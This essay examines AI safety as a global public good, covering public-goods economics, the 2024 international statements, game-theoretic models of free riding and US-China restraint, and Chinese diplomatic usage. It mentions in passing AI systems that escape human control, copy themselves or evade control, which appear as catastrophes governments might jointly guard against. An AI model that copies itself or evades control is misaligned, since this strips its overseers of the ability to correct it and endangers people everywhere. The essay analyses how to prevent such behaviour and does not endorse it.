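# How Governments, Companies and Civil Society Respond to AI Safety as a Global Public Good

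## Global public goods and the claim that AI safety is one

A global public good benefits people across the world, nobody can be excluded from it, and one person's use does not leave less for others. A stable climate is the usual example. Since 2024, some scientists, scholars and officials have applied the term to artificial intelligence (AI) or to AI safety, the work of preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control involving AI systems. They hope the term will help states and companies act together on risks that none of them can remove alone.

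The term "public good" has an exact meaning in economics and a looser one in diplomacy, where it can refer to almost anything that ought to benefit everyone. Writing on AI uses both meanings, sometimes in the same document.

### What economists mean by a public good

Economists classify goods by two properties. A good is rival if one party's use leaves less for everyone else, and excludable if its owner can keep out those who do not pay. Combining the two gives four kinds of good. The examples below come from *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), a research paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues.

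| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: an oil reserve | Club good: a satellite network |
| **Non-excludable** | Common good: fish stocks in the ocean | Public good: a stable climate |

A satellite network is a club good because a new subscriber takes nothing from the others, but the operator can cut off anyone who stops paying. Nobody can be excluded from a stable climate, which makes it a public good rather than a club good.

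Paul Samuelson gave the theory its modern form in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954). He asked how much of a public good a society should buy. With a private good, each buyer compares the price with what one more unit is worth to that buyer. With a public good everybody enjoys the same unit at once, so the right amount is the one at which the benefits of a further unit, added up over all *n* people, equal its cost:

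b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ = c

Someone deciding alone considers only their own b and stops buying when it falls to c. At that point the sum on the left is still larger than c, so the group would gain from buying more. Economists call this shortfall underprovision.

Suppose that a method for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI models costs $20 million to develop and would spare each of ten companies $5 million in expected losses. Together the companies would gain $50 million, but a company that paid the full cost itself would lose $15 million. A company that waited for another to pay would gain $5 million without paying anything, which is called free riding. If all ten wait, nobody develops the method.

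Mancur Olson developed a general theory of this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that a shared interest is not enough to make a group act, especially a large one. He also described an exception. If one of the ten companies itself stood to lose $25 million, it would pay the $20 million whatever the others did, and they would benefit too. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged".

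Inside a country, the government can tax everyone and buy the good. Inge Kaul, an economist at the United Nations Development Programme, did much to extend the analysis to goods that cross borders, where no government can tax everyone. *Global Public Goods* (1999), which Kaul edited with Isabelle Grunberg and Marc Stern, defines a good as global if its benefits reach many countries, do not favour one part of the population and do not come at the expense of later generations. On Kaul's account, states behave much as private buyers do at home, each weighing its own benefit against its own cost.

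Blomquist and colleagues argue that a company that makes its AI systems safer pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit, because the protection extends to people in other countries who are not its customers. By the same argument, a state pays the full cost of safety measures that also protect other states, so both companies and states will tend to spend too little on safety.

The argument that AI safety is a global public good applies to the protection it provides, but the things that produce this protection may be different kinds of goods. Computing power, research money and specialists are rival and excludable. Research findings are somewhere in between. Blomquist and colleagues expect them to spread through the field eventually, because AI researchers have usually published openly. This argument is weaker than the one about protection, because a company can stop publishing and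 keep a safety technique to itself, but it cannot prevent others from benefiting from a lower chance of worldwide catastrophe.

### The claim before 2024

An early version of the claim appears in Wulfsohn's *Friendly AI as a global public good* (2016), an essay for the research group AI Impacts. Wulfsohn used "friendly AI" to mean a safe system far more capable than any human and used for the benefit of humanity, so the definition covered who benefits as well as safety.

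Wulfsohn analysed the two halves using a scheme from the economist Scott Barrett, who classifies global public goods by how countries' contributions combine. The technical half (giving a system the right values and keeping control of it) resembles defence against asteroids, because one capable country can do it for everybody and will often have enough reason to. The other half resembles the non-use of nuclear weapons, because every country that could seize the system's benefits for itself must refrain from doing so. Wulfsohn thought this half was harder and would undermine the technical half, because governments that expect their rivals to seize the benefits will race and skimp on the technical work.

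Wulfsohn's suggested remedy was a treaty, together with a taboo like the one that has kept states from using nuclear weapons since 1945. He traced that taboo partly to a shared understanding of how bad a nuclear war would be, and hoped that a similar understanding of AI could have a similar effect. The essay covers only a future in which governments lead AI development. Wulfsohn noted that industry led it in 2016. Companies still build the most capable systems, so his analysis of state incentives only partly applies today.

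### Four statements of 2024

Between July and September 2024 four groups published documents that attached the phrase to AI in one way or another.

Wang, Jia and colleagues released the *AI Safety as Global Public Goods Working Report* at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. Blomquist and colleagues attribute it to "government and academic institutions" and describe it as a policy analysis concerned with safety, reliability and fairness. On this view, the shared good is the ability to govern AI, because one country can copy another's working rules without taking anything away from it, as countries have done in aviation and nuclear safety. At the same conference, Wei Kai, who directs AI research at a Chinese telecommunications academy, made the narrower argument that independent testers of AI models provide a public good because they lower safety costs for the whole industry, according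 to Concordia AI (2024), a social enterprise based in Beijing and Singapore that hosted the discussion.

In early September, Chinese and Western scientists met in Venice for the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports that the computer scientists Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the meeting, and that the Safe AI Forum hosted it with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank. The signatories listed in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* include people from industry and government bodies, such as the chief scientist of the Chinese company Zhipu AI and the head of Singapore's AI safety institute. Gardels, who co-founded the Berggruen Institute and so wrote as one of the hosts, presented the meeting in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*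 as an heir to the manifesto against nuclear weapons that Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell issued in 1955.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) uses the phrase in its title and once in its text, where it argues that because the risks are global, states must "recognize AI safety as a global public good" and govern the risks together. (The Chinese version, which Tsinghua AIR published as *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是"全球公共产品",全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), uses 全球公共产品, literally "global public product".) The statement does not mention rivalry, exclusion or free riding. An economist would want another step in the argument, because protection against a global risk can still be something that its owner sells.

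In the rest of the statement, the scientists proposed practical steps, starting with agreements among national safety authorities on registering models and reporting incidents. They wanted developers of models above set capability thresholds to make a convincing case for safety before release, with independent audits. They also asked for research into ways of checking the claims of developers and other states. Governments and philanthropists would pay for this research through funds that would eventually reach "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development.

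The third document, *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), came two weeks later. According to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, 21 researchers and policy experts signed it on 22 September after a meeting at UN headquarters. Bengio and the social scientist Alondra Nelson sponsored it, and the signatories included people from Google, IBM, Alibaba Cloud and the South Korean company Naver. The third of its ten points, headed "Fostering AI as a global public good", commits the signatories to AI systems that benefit humanity, respect human rights and help with the UN's development goals.

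The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in the same month. The Secretary-General had set up the body in October 2023. According to the preface of the Chinese edition, the United Nations' *治理人工智能，助力造福人类* (2024), its members served in a personal capacity and broadly agreed on the findings, though no member was committed to every point. They recommended an international scientific panel, an AI standards exchange, a capacity-building network and a global fund. In the passage that Blomquist and colleagues quote, the members wrote that pooling scientific knowledge globally enables "joint investment in a global public good".

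Blomquist and colleagues compared the four documents and found that they differ both on what safety covers and on what the good is:

| Statement | What safety covers | What the public good is |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai working report | One part of governance | Governance capacity and practices |
| Venice statement | Technical measures against catastrophe | Safety protocols and ways of verifying them |
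| Manhattan Declaration | A broader idea that takes in effects on society | Scientific knowledge and research cooperation |
| *Governing AI for Humanity* | One aspect of balanced development | Several at once: knowledge, standards, capacity, infrastructure |

The right-hand column is an interpretation, and it does not fit the wording of at least two of the documents well. The scientists in Venice called AI safety itself a global public good. Safety is an outcome, while protocols are a means to it that a company can patent or hide. The signatories of the Manhattan Declaration asked for open science and shared research, but they called AI itself a global public good. GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a global public good* repeats that description. The sentence quoted from the UN report concerns only scientific knowledge, and the longer list in the table reflects the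 body's recommendations as a whole.

The four are also not independent endorsements. Bengio helped to convene the Venice meeting and co-sponsored the Manhattan Declaration. At least six of the declaration's 21 signatories sat on the UN body, and one of them, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also signed the Venice statement. In the autumn of 2024, a fairly small circle of scientists and policy experts was using the phrase, and they had not agreed on what it meant.

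### AI as a public good and AI safety as a public good

The largest difference in that usage is between calling AI a public good and calling AI safety one. A person can consistently accept either claim and reject the other.

Most AI does not meet the economist's definition of a public good. Chips are rival, since two users cannot run different jobs on the same processor at full speed. A model that a company runs on its own servers is excludable, because the company can charge for access or block whole countries. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes the usual market view, in which data, models and computing power are all private goods exchanged under property and contract. The paper itself focuses on a third approach, stewardship by the communities that produce and depend on these resources. A model that anyone can download is closer to a public good,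 although users still need chips to run it. *The Global 50* (Dubai Future Foundation, 2024) concluded that AI was "not yet" a good candidate for a public good, because systems lose effectiveness over time and need continuing money for tuning and support. Blomquist and colleagues also see a political obstacle in the limits that the United States placed on the transfer of AI technology in January 2025, which they treat as exclusion in practice.

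People who call AI a global public good are therefore mostly proposing that AI should be available to everyone and that somebody should pay to make it so. This is the most natural reading of the third point of the Manhattan Declaration, and of the remark by China's premier, Li Qiang, in July 2025 that AI should be an international public good. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that remark along with his support for capacity building in the Global South.

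The claim that AI safety is a global public good is first of all a description, and it fits global catastrophes well. If somebody lowers the chance that an AI system escapes human control or helps to start a pandemic, everyone on earth is safer, including those who paid nothing. The description fits less well as the harm becomes more local. A check that stops a hospital's AI system from misreading scans protects that hospital's patients, and the hospital has its own reasons to pay for it. Blomquist and colleagues count bias and breaches of privacy among the harms that AI safety should prevent, and much of that protection stays within one country. They acknowledge this, but point out that nuclear, aviation and food safety all began as local or national concerns and later grew into international standards, and they think AI safety could take the same route.

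The two claims also lead to different demands. People who want AI to be a public good will ask leading countries to share models, chips and training, while people who hold that AI safety is a public good will ask them to spend money on precautions and perhaps to hold back. These demands can conflict, because a developer that lets anyone download a powerful model widens access but gives up most of its control over misuse. A government that wants access to AI may welcome the first claim and be wary of the second, so its use of "global public good" is hard to interpret without knowing which claim it is making.

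### The hopes and doubts of the 2025 paper

Blomquist and colleagues published their paper on 11 March 2025. The sixteen authors work at institutions that include the University of Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Concordia AI, Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They state that co-authorship does not imply agreement with every point. Several were close to the events of 2024. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, for example, had signed the Manhattan Declaration. The doubts in the paper deserve some weight because they come from people with a stake in the idea.

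The paper describes four expected advantages of the framing. It gives governments a reason to coordinate, by showing that joint action serves each state's own interest and that separate action will produce too little safety. It supports the case for public money, since markets underprovide public goods. It points to existing institutions for climate and public health, and to ways of funding them. The fourth advantage draws on Olson's concept of privileged groups. A great power might set and enforce safety standards for its own purposes, and the rest of the world would benefit even without an agreement, though the paper warns that great powers acting alone may also speed up a race.

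An advocate could now make all four arguments. It is less clear whether they would persuade a ministry or a company to act. On that question Blomquist and colleagues rely on analogy, writing that clean air and freedom from infectious disease, once people framed them as basic needs, "animated collective responses" to pollution and pandemics. They offer no case in which the phrase "global public good" changed what anyone did about AI.

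Their doubts are more specific, and the first is about responsibility. A handful of companies and states build the most advanced AI systems, so it is natural to hold them accountable for the dangers. Calling safety a global public good suggests that everyone is responsible for it, which may make those few less accountable.

Rivalry between states raises another doubt. A government that spends on safety may fear that its competitor is spending on offensive capabilities instead. Each would then neglect safety, even though both would prefer that neither did. Many states are also reluctant to accept any authority above their own, and nobody has yet worked out how to verify compliance.

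Poorer countries have their own reasons to be suspicious. In climate negotiations, they feared that limits on emissions would slow their growth. This led to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries share the task but do not carry equal burdens. They could see AI safety rules as a similar threat to their growth. According to Blomquist and colleagues, critics of climate governance have also argued that talk of global public goods can impose uniform duties for a problem that a few countries caused, and can hide the power of the states that write the rules. Others object that the concept treats the state's role as fixing markets, and so draws attention away from unequal access.

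Calling AI safety a global public good could worsen the free riding that the label describes. If governments expect firms to pay for safety research and share whatever they learn, the firms may do less of it.

The remaining doubt is technical, and Blomquist and colleagues call it the "safety-capability paradox". Tools that show researchers how a model reaches its answers can help them catch dangerous behaviour, but also help them build a stronger model. Some safety work, such as incident reporting, shutdown mechanisms and filters for harmful content, can be separated fairly cleanly from work on capabilities, but research on aligning models with human intentions is much harder to separate. A state that regards AI as a strategic asset therefore has a reason to keep some of its safety research secret, and a company can describe ordinary product improvement as safety work. This doubt is hard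 to resolve together with the one about poorer countries, because leading states have most reason to refuse the transfers of technical knowledge that poorer countries ask for.

Blomquist and colleagues end with a research agenda and recommend no policy. Part of the agenda concerns how people respond when AI safety is framed as a global public good. They ask how different stakeholders interpret the framing across cultural and political settings, and what makes organisations willing to join international coordination mechanisms (declarations, treaties, scientific panels, networks, standards and funds) when AI safety is framed this way. They also ask how far the framing has driven collective action, if at all. They want separate answers for government agencies, international organisations, industry leaders and civil society.

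The evidence on these questions is easy to misread because calling AI safety a global public good, joining a mechanism and spending money are different acts. The people who signed the Manhattan Declaration used the phrase, which cost them almost nothing. A government can join a mechanism by sending a delegate to a meeting. The funds that the scientists in Venice asked for would require money. These acts can also occur in the reverse order or independently. If a state joins a network and pays for a safety institute without ever having called AI safety a public good, its conduct is evidence of cooperation but not of any effect of the framing.

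## What a change of description can do in a collective action problem

Calling AI safety a global public good can lead a government or company to contribute only by changing what decision-makers care about, what they expect others to do, or what they think they stand to gain or lose, since the description does not lower the cost of safety work. Which of these changes would help depends on how different parties' contributions combine to provide protection.

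### Three ways contributions combine

Economists used to assume that the amount of a public good equals the sum of everyone's contributions. In 1983, Jack Hirshleifer analysed two alternatives. With a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone. For example, an island's protection from flooding depends on the lowest stretch of its dyke. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts.

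Barrett's *Why cooperate?* applied the same distinction to states, using the terms aggregate efforts, weakest links and single best efforts. *Book Review* (Anomaly, 2009), which discusses Barrett's book, describes a spectrum. At one end, a single country could build a system that deflects an asteroid. In the middle, slowing climate change takes many countries but could succeed without a small country such as Monaco. At the other end, the world can eradicate polio only if every country takes part.

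Blomquist and colleagues give an AI safety example of each kind. For the single best effort, it is a technical breakthrough that others could adopt, such as a mathematical method for proving that a system will behave as intended. For the weakest link, it is basic safety monitoring, because unsafe development in one country can endanger all the others. For the sum, they suggest that states jointly develop standards for safety assessment. This example is less clear, since they also warn that developers may move to countries with laxer rules, and one such country could undo much of the others' work. Testing is a simpler example, because catching each dangerous model before release removes some risk, whether or not evaluators catch the next one.

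Barrett also describes mutual restraint, which requires states to refrain from something, such as testing nuclear weapons, and coordination, which requires them to do the same thing, such as using one technical standard. According to Barrett's table, which Wulfsohn reproduced for AI Impacts (2016), neither kind of public good needs shared financing. Enforcement is difficult for mutual restraint but not for coordination, which only needs enough countries to take part. Restraint in AI development would often be a weakest-link problem, because a single state that raced ahead could endanger everyone.

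### An example with ten states

Suppose ten states can each contribute to AI safety at a cost of 1. In the sum case, each contribution gives every state, including the contributor, a benefit of 0.3. If all ten contribute, each receives 3 at a cost of 1, for a net gain of 2.

Each state still does better by not contributing. A contribution costs it 1 and returns only 0.3 to it, leaving it 0.7 worse off whatever the others do. If the other nine contribute and it does not, it gains 2.7 instead of 2. When all ten reason this way, no state contributes or gains anything. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

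A state that cared about the other nine might decide differently. Let *w* be the weight that it gives to a unit of another state's gain, compared with a unit of its own. It will contribute if

0.3 + (9 × 0.3 × *w*) ≥ 1

which means that *w* must be at least 0.7 ÷ 2.7, or about 0.26. The government would have to value a benefit to foreigners at roughly a quarter of the same benefit to its own citizens. Few foreign aid budgets suggest a weight that high.

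In the weakest-link case, every state receives 3 if all ten contribute and nothing if even one abstains. Each contributor still gives up 1. A state that contributes therefore gains 2 if the other nine do too, and loses 1 if any of them abstains. Both full participation and no participation are stable, and a state's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. If *q* is the probability that all nine others contribute, a state does at least as well by contributing when 3*q* is at least 1, or *q* is at least one-third.

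That threshold is harder to reach than it sounds, because it is the probability that all nine contribute. If the nine decide independently, each must be about 88.5% likely to contribute, since 0.885 to the ninth power is about one-third. Joining brings an expected gain of 0.16 if each is 90% likely to contribute, but an expected loss of 0.60 if each is 80% likely. In practice states watch one another, and a treaty can use this by binding nobody until all ten have ratified it. A state can then join without risking a wasted contribution.

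In the best-effort case, one contribution is enough to give everybody 3. A state that provides the good alone gains 2, so any of the ten would be willing to do it. But it would gain 3 if another state did it first, so each has a reason to wait. If they cannot agree on who should provide the good, the only stable outcome in which all ten behave alike is for each to provide it with a probability of about 11.5%, which leaves a 30% chance that nobody does. A state that knew it was the only capable provider would provide the good.

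Hirshleifer expected free riding to be mildest with weakest-link goods, where a state that shirks loses the good for itself too, and worst with best-shot goods, where a second contribution is useless. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* describes experiments that strongly confirmed this ranking when participants moved in turn. Barrett is more hopeful about best-shot goods, which he calls single best efforts, because his examples include dangers so large that one capable country would pay by itself to remove them. The two views are compatible, because a best-shot good is easy to supply when one state has the means and a strong enough interest, but hard to supply when several states could do it and each would rather another paid.

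### What a description could alter

The same inequality describes a state's decision in all three cases. It contributes if

*b* + *wB* + *r* ≥ *c*

where *b* is the benefit that it expects its own contribution to bring it, *B* is the benefit that it expects the contribution to bring the other states together, *w* is again its concern for them, *r* is the damage to its reputation if it abstains, and *c* is the cost. In the weakest-link case *b* and *B* depend on what the state believes others will do. A public-good framing could therefore act on concern, on beliefs, on the perceived size of the benefits, or on reputation. With the numbers from the example, the requirements are:

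| What the framing changes | Sum | Weakest link | Best effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | Must reach a weight of 0.26 | At a weight of 0.26, a one-in-ten chance that all others contribute is enough | Matters if no state gains enough to pay alone |
| Beliefs about others | Make no difference to a self-interested state | The chance that all others contribute must reach one in three | Can backfire, because a state that expects another to provide will wait |
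| Perceived benefit | A state's own return must rise from 0.3 to 1 | Doubling the benefit to 6 lowers the required chance to one in six | One state must see that its own benefit exceeds the cost |
| Reputational cost of abstaining | Must reach 0.7 | A cost of 0.4 lowers the required chance to one in five | Works mainly on a state that others expect to provide |

The weakest-link column gives advocates of the framing the most to work with. There a state does not have to become more generous. It only has to become more confident, and a public statement by all ten might achieve that if the statement were believable. The sum column is much less promising. Better news about the other states does not help, because a self-interested state prefers to abstain even when it is certain that everyone else will contribute. (Some people do contribute on condition that others do, and beliefs would matter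 to a government that behaved in the same way.)

The technical meaning of "global public good" also gives governments an argument for not contributing. An official who learns that AI safety is non-excludable learns, correctly, that the country will be protected even if it contributes nothing. The looser diplomatic meaning appeals to concern and reputation instead. It does not change the incentives, so it works only if officials respond to that appeal.

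Reputational pressure also depends on other states being able to see who has abstained. They can easily see who has signed a declaration, but it is much harder to see whether a government has slowed a secret project or paid for serious testing. A state can therefore avoid most of the embarrassment by signing, so this pressure may add signatories without improving safety.

Environmental treaties give a rough idea of what appeals can achieve. In *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation* (2016), Barrett distinguishes three kinds of treaty: those that implore states to act in the common interest, those that make members punish free riders, and those that coordinate what states do. Barrett found that states generally struggle to cooperate voluntarily or enforce agreements, but coordinate fairly easily. A framing that only implores would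 belong to the first group. A framing would have better prospects if it helped states see a problem as one of coordination, provided the problem really was one.

Experiments have measured how much the wording of such games changes behaviour, but the inequality already suggests how the effects would differ between problems. A change in people's concern would matter most in a sum problem, while a change in what they expect others to do could help in a weakest-link problem and do harm in a best-effort one.

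### Privileged groups

In Olson's privileged group, at least one member gains enough from the public good to provide it whatever the others do. Suppose one of the ten states receives 1.2 from each contribution instead of 0.3, perhaps because it has more to lose from an accident. It will contribute in its own interest, and the other nine will receive 0.3 each without doing anything. They still have no reason to contribute, so in the sum case the world gets one contribution out of a possible ten. A privileged group gets some of the public good, but it can still fall far short of the best amount.

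The effect differs for the other two kinds of good. In the best-effort case, one such member is enough to solve the problem. In the weakest-link case, that member's own contribution achieves nothing while others abstain, but it may be able to pay them to participate. If full participation were worth 12 to it, it could pay all ten states' costs and still gain 2.

A public-good framing does little to persuade such a member, since its decision does not rest on concern for others. An account of the losses it would suffer itself would be more relevant. Blomquist and colleagues consider describing AI safety as a matter of national security. They think this could attract attention and money but might narrow the range of risks that governments consider and make international collaboration harder. This trade-off is to be expected from an appeal to self-interest, which raises a state's estimate of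 its own benefit but may also make the state more suspicious of others.

Frontier AI has some features of a privileged group, because the few countries that build the most capable systems could pay for a lot of safety research on their own. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that an advanced country that is not competing with the others could act as a "safety entrepreneur" and share its findings more freely, but they note that the states with the most advanced AI are currently rivals.

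### How far AI safety fits the definition

Protection against a worldwide catastrophe meets the definition of a public good, but much of the work that produces it also improves the contributor's own AI systems. In the example's terms, suppose a contribution of 1 gives everyone 0.3 in added safety and gives the contributor another 0.8 in capability. The contributor now receives 1.1 in return and will do the work without persuasion.

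The overlap between safety and capability can therefore reduce free riding, but it can also leave rivals worse off. If the contributor's new lead harms each rival by more than the 0.3 that the rival gains in safety, rivals will treat the work as a move in the race. If the contributor also keeps its findings secret, others may not get the 0.3.

Blomquist and colleagues think that researchers can separate testing protocols from work on capability, but not evaluation methods that depend on sophisticated AI reasoning. As models improve and testers need more capable systems to test them, more evaluation work may become inseparable from capability work. To share such work safely, Blomquist and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries, or rules for disclosing a method's principles without its sensitive details.

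Companies can keep safety techniques to themselves, but *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an international research project that would make its safety findings a public good by publishing them for everyone. Member states would own or cheaply license any other innovations with commercial value, and the licences would be a club good that gave countries a reason to join.

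Market access could serve the same purpose if the contributing states agreed to buy AI systems only from countries that met their safety rules. The lower risk of catastrophe would still reach everybody, but access to the market would be a club good. In the sum example, a state that lost at least 0.7 by being shut out would do at least as well by contributing, even if it cared nothing for the others. Anomaly credits trade sanctions with solving both the free-rider problem and the problem of mutual assurance in the ozone treaty. This arrangement would work by making part of the benefit excludable, so the prospects for safety may improve as the incentives become less like those of a pure public good.

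Applying the term too broadly can also weaken it. Anomaly criticises Barrett for treating the protection of human rights and a ban on some uses of cloning as global public goods, and asks writers to distinguish what people everywhere desire from what a particular moral theory holds to be desirable. People everywhere clearly want to prevent an AI system from killing millions of people. Some of the other candidates Blomquist and colleagues discuss, such as human agency and equitable development, depend more on how people understand them. A government can support these and still deny that it has received a benefit it should pay for.

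### The case for restraint between the United States and China

Many of the hardest questions about a global approach concern two countries. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, found wide agreement among papers on the subject that competition undermines precautions. The main disagreement was over whether developers and states could make cooperation credible and enforceable.

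In November, Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, published Martin and Kelly's (2026) *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*. The article argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is "the rational choice for each state". A simple model shows what must be true for that conclusion to hold.

Suppose that two powers each receive 3 if both hold back. A power that races alone receives 6 if nothing goes wrong, and the other receives 0. If both race, each can expect 2, because they share the chance of winning and pay the costs of a contest. Any race carries some risk of a disaster that would leave both powers with −10, and for simplicity this risk is the same whether one races or both do. The expected results for one power are:

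| | No risk of disaster | 10% risk | 25% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 6 | 4.4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 0.8 | −1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | −1 | −2.5 |

With no risk or a risk of 10%, this is a prisoner's dilemma: each power would rather race whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. At a risk above about 19%, racing alone becomes worse than mutual restraint. At 25%, each power will do what it expects the other to do.

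Game theorists call this second kind of game a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone, and neither wants to wait for the stag while the other chases rabbits. Boris Babic and Brian Wong argued in Fortune (2026) that competition over AI looks more like a stag hunt than a race, although the gains they had in mind included trade and avoiding dangerous misunderstandings as well as restraint. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses nuclear weapons to contrast the stag hunt with the prisoner's dilemma. Building them can be a prisoner's dilemma, since a country that builds them alone can take something from its rival, but using them against a rival that can retaliate is a stag hunt, because neither side gains by striking first.

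The answer thus depends on the numbers. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that a formal model by Abraham and colleagues also produces a prisoner's dilemma in only part of its range and a stag hunt elsewhere. Martin and Kelly's conclusion is strongest if both governments believe that a race is very dangerous. Describing AI safety as a public good does not give them that belief. Evidence about the danger would be more likely to change what they believe, and so which game they think they are playing.

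In the stag hunt, even a shared fear of disaster would not be enough to ensure that both powers hold back. With the 25% risk in the table, a power should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 60% likely to do the same. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can constrain frontier development in ways that independent auditors can check. Such verification would raise each side's confidence that the other will hold back, without requiring either to trust the other's intentions.

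Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, makes a similar case, drawing on experience of international work against money laundering. Wagman proposes that the two governments set aside their disagreements about values and military use and agree on a few catastrophes that neither wants, such as AI systems that copy themselves and evade control. They would choose warning signs in advance, including a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or unusual growth in computing power. If the signs appeared faster than safeguards improved, both would slow or pause specified work.

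Wagman accepts that no inspection system would be perfect and aims to make cheating easy enough to detect, and the penalty heavy enough, that complying is the better choice. The model shows how this could work even in a prisoner's dilemma. With a 10% risk of disaster, a power that cheats while the other holds back gains 1.4. If inspectors catch half of all cheating, a penalty worth more than 2.8 outweighs that gain. The other side must be able to impose the penalty before the cheat has built a decisive lead.

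Game theory can also support a more pessimistic view. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Root (2026) models the competition between the United States and China as a series of interactions, starting with a single round. In that round, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. A single round is a pessimistic assumption for most diplomacy, because rivals who meet repeatedly can punish a betrayal in the next round. It may be fair here if the winner of the race could prevent the loser from ever retaliating.

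States may also cheat where inspectors cannot look. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that governments could sign agreements and continue the restricted work through classified programmes or private companies. It adds that a new administration can drop what its predecessor negotiated, as happened to the 2023 US executive order requiring developers to share safety information. Even an audit that establishes what a state is doing now cannot bind its next government.

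Another difficulty is that the two sides may not be equally advanced. Goldstein and Salib argued in Lawfare in March 2025 that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is, since both powers would then obtain transformative AI at about the same time and preserve the balance between them. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, considered the case where there is a gap and concluded that China would not accept a deal that kept it permanently in second place. Salib thinks Washington would need to threaten trade restrictions to get an agreement. Such a threat gives China more reason to agree, but it may also convince Beijing that the purpose of restraint is to hold China back.

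A government that sees very little risk may not want restraint on any terms. If its leaders expect a race to bring medical advances and economic growth sooner, they may prefer that both sides race. When both sides have this preference, game theorists call the situation deadlock. Verification doesn't help then, because neither side wants an agreement to verify.

Some cooperation would be possible even then. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a security interest in making AI safer without trusting China, sharing frontier models or slowing its own work. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, give a selfish reason to go further. Rivals that see American AI as a severe threat may take extreme preventive action, so the United States might protect itself by showing that it would not use powerful AI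 to threaten them.

Governments have already restrained themselves for their own reasons in at least one case. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a limit on the role of AI that the US and China announced when their leaders met. They negotiated when and how to announce it, but each had already decided that the policy was in its own interest. Neither needed to verify the other's compliance before adopting it, which made agreement far easier than it would be on a pause that could cause one of them to lose the lead.

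## How China and the United States describe the problem

In July 2025 the United States and China published AI plans three days apart. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan was subtitled "Winning the Race". The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, described AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity". Neither government described AI safety that way, although scientists from both countries had done so in Venice ten months earlier.

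### China's Action Plan

The Chinese plan uses the phrase once, in its opening paragraph, and does not explain it. Its thirteen proposals make its meaning clearer. The plan called on countries to build computing infrastructure, pool data, support open-source software and help the Global South in "truly accessing and utilizing AI". It also asked governments to "reduce and remove technology barriers", the best known of which was the American limit on exports of advanced chips.

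The tenth proposal, on safety governance, covers risk assessment, a system for testing AI, shared information about threats, emergency response and more research into how models reach their answers. The drafters used the term "public good" for AI as a whole, though an economist would apply it to some of these safety measures, such as a published warning about a dangerous flaw. Their most specific requests to leading countries are for joint laboratories, infrastructure projects and training, listed under capacity building. They set no budget, deadline or penalty for these.

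The wording came from China's top leaders. President Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that AI could be an international public good that benefits humanity, and Premier Li Qiang repeated the idea in Shanghai when the plan came out. That autumn, Xi promoted a new World AI Cooperation Organization at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea. Reuters reported in *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at APEC in counter to U.S.* (2025) that he hoped the organization would make AI a public good for the international community. All of these statements were about AI rather than AI safety.

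### The Chinese words for "public good" and "safety"

Chinese economists use 公共产品 (*gonggong chanpin*, "public products") for public goods in the technical sense, alongside 公共物品 (*gonggong wupin*, "public articles"), so a speaker who uses the first term may mean nothing unusual by it. Chinese diplomats, however, usually apply it to something that China provides to other countries. They have called the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad, an international public good. In May 2020 Xi promised to make Chinese Covid-19 vaccines a global public good. Neither example fits the economists' definition, because a dose of vaccine is rival and excludable, and a Belt and Road port can turn ships away.

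Western scholars have also described public goods as goods that a leading state supplies. Charles Kindleberger argued that the depression of the 1930s was so severe partly because Britain could no longer supply goods such as open markets and emergency lending, and the United States would not. Joseph Nye applied this argument to China in *The Kindleberger Trap* (2017), warning that a rising China might free ride instead of contributing. A Chinese official who lists the public goods that China provides is therefore also making a claim about China's rank.

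Nadège Rolland's *China's Vision for a New World Order* (2020) describes a related aim of the Chinese leadership, *huayuquan*, or "discourse power". A state has this power when other countries discuss world affairs in its terms. On this view, Beijing benefits from getting a phrase like "international public good" into UN documents even if nobody pays for anything as a result.

Describing safety as something governments supply suits some kinds of safety work better than others. A government can supply testing tools, training or a model that anyone may download, but a promise to supply public products does not cover mutual restraint.

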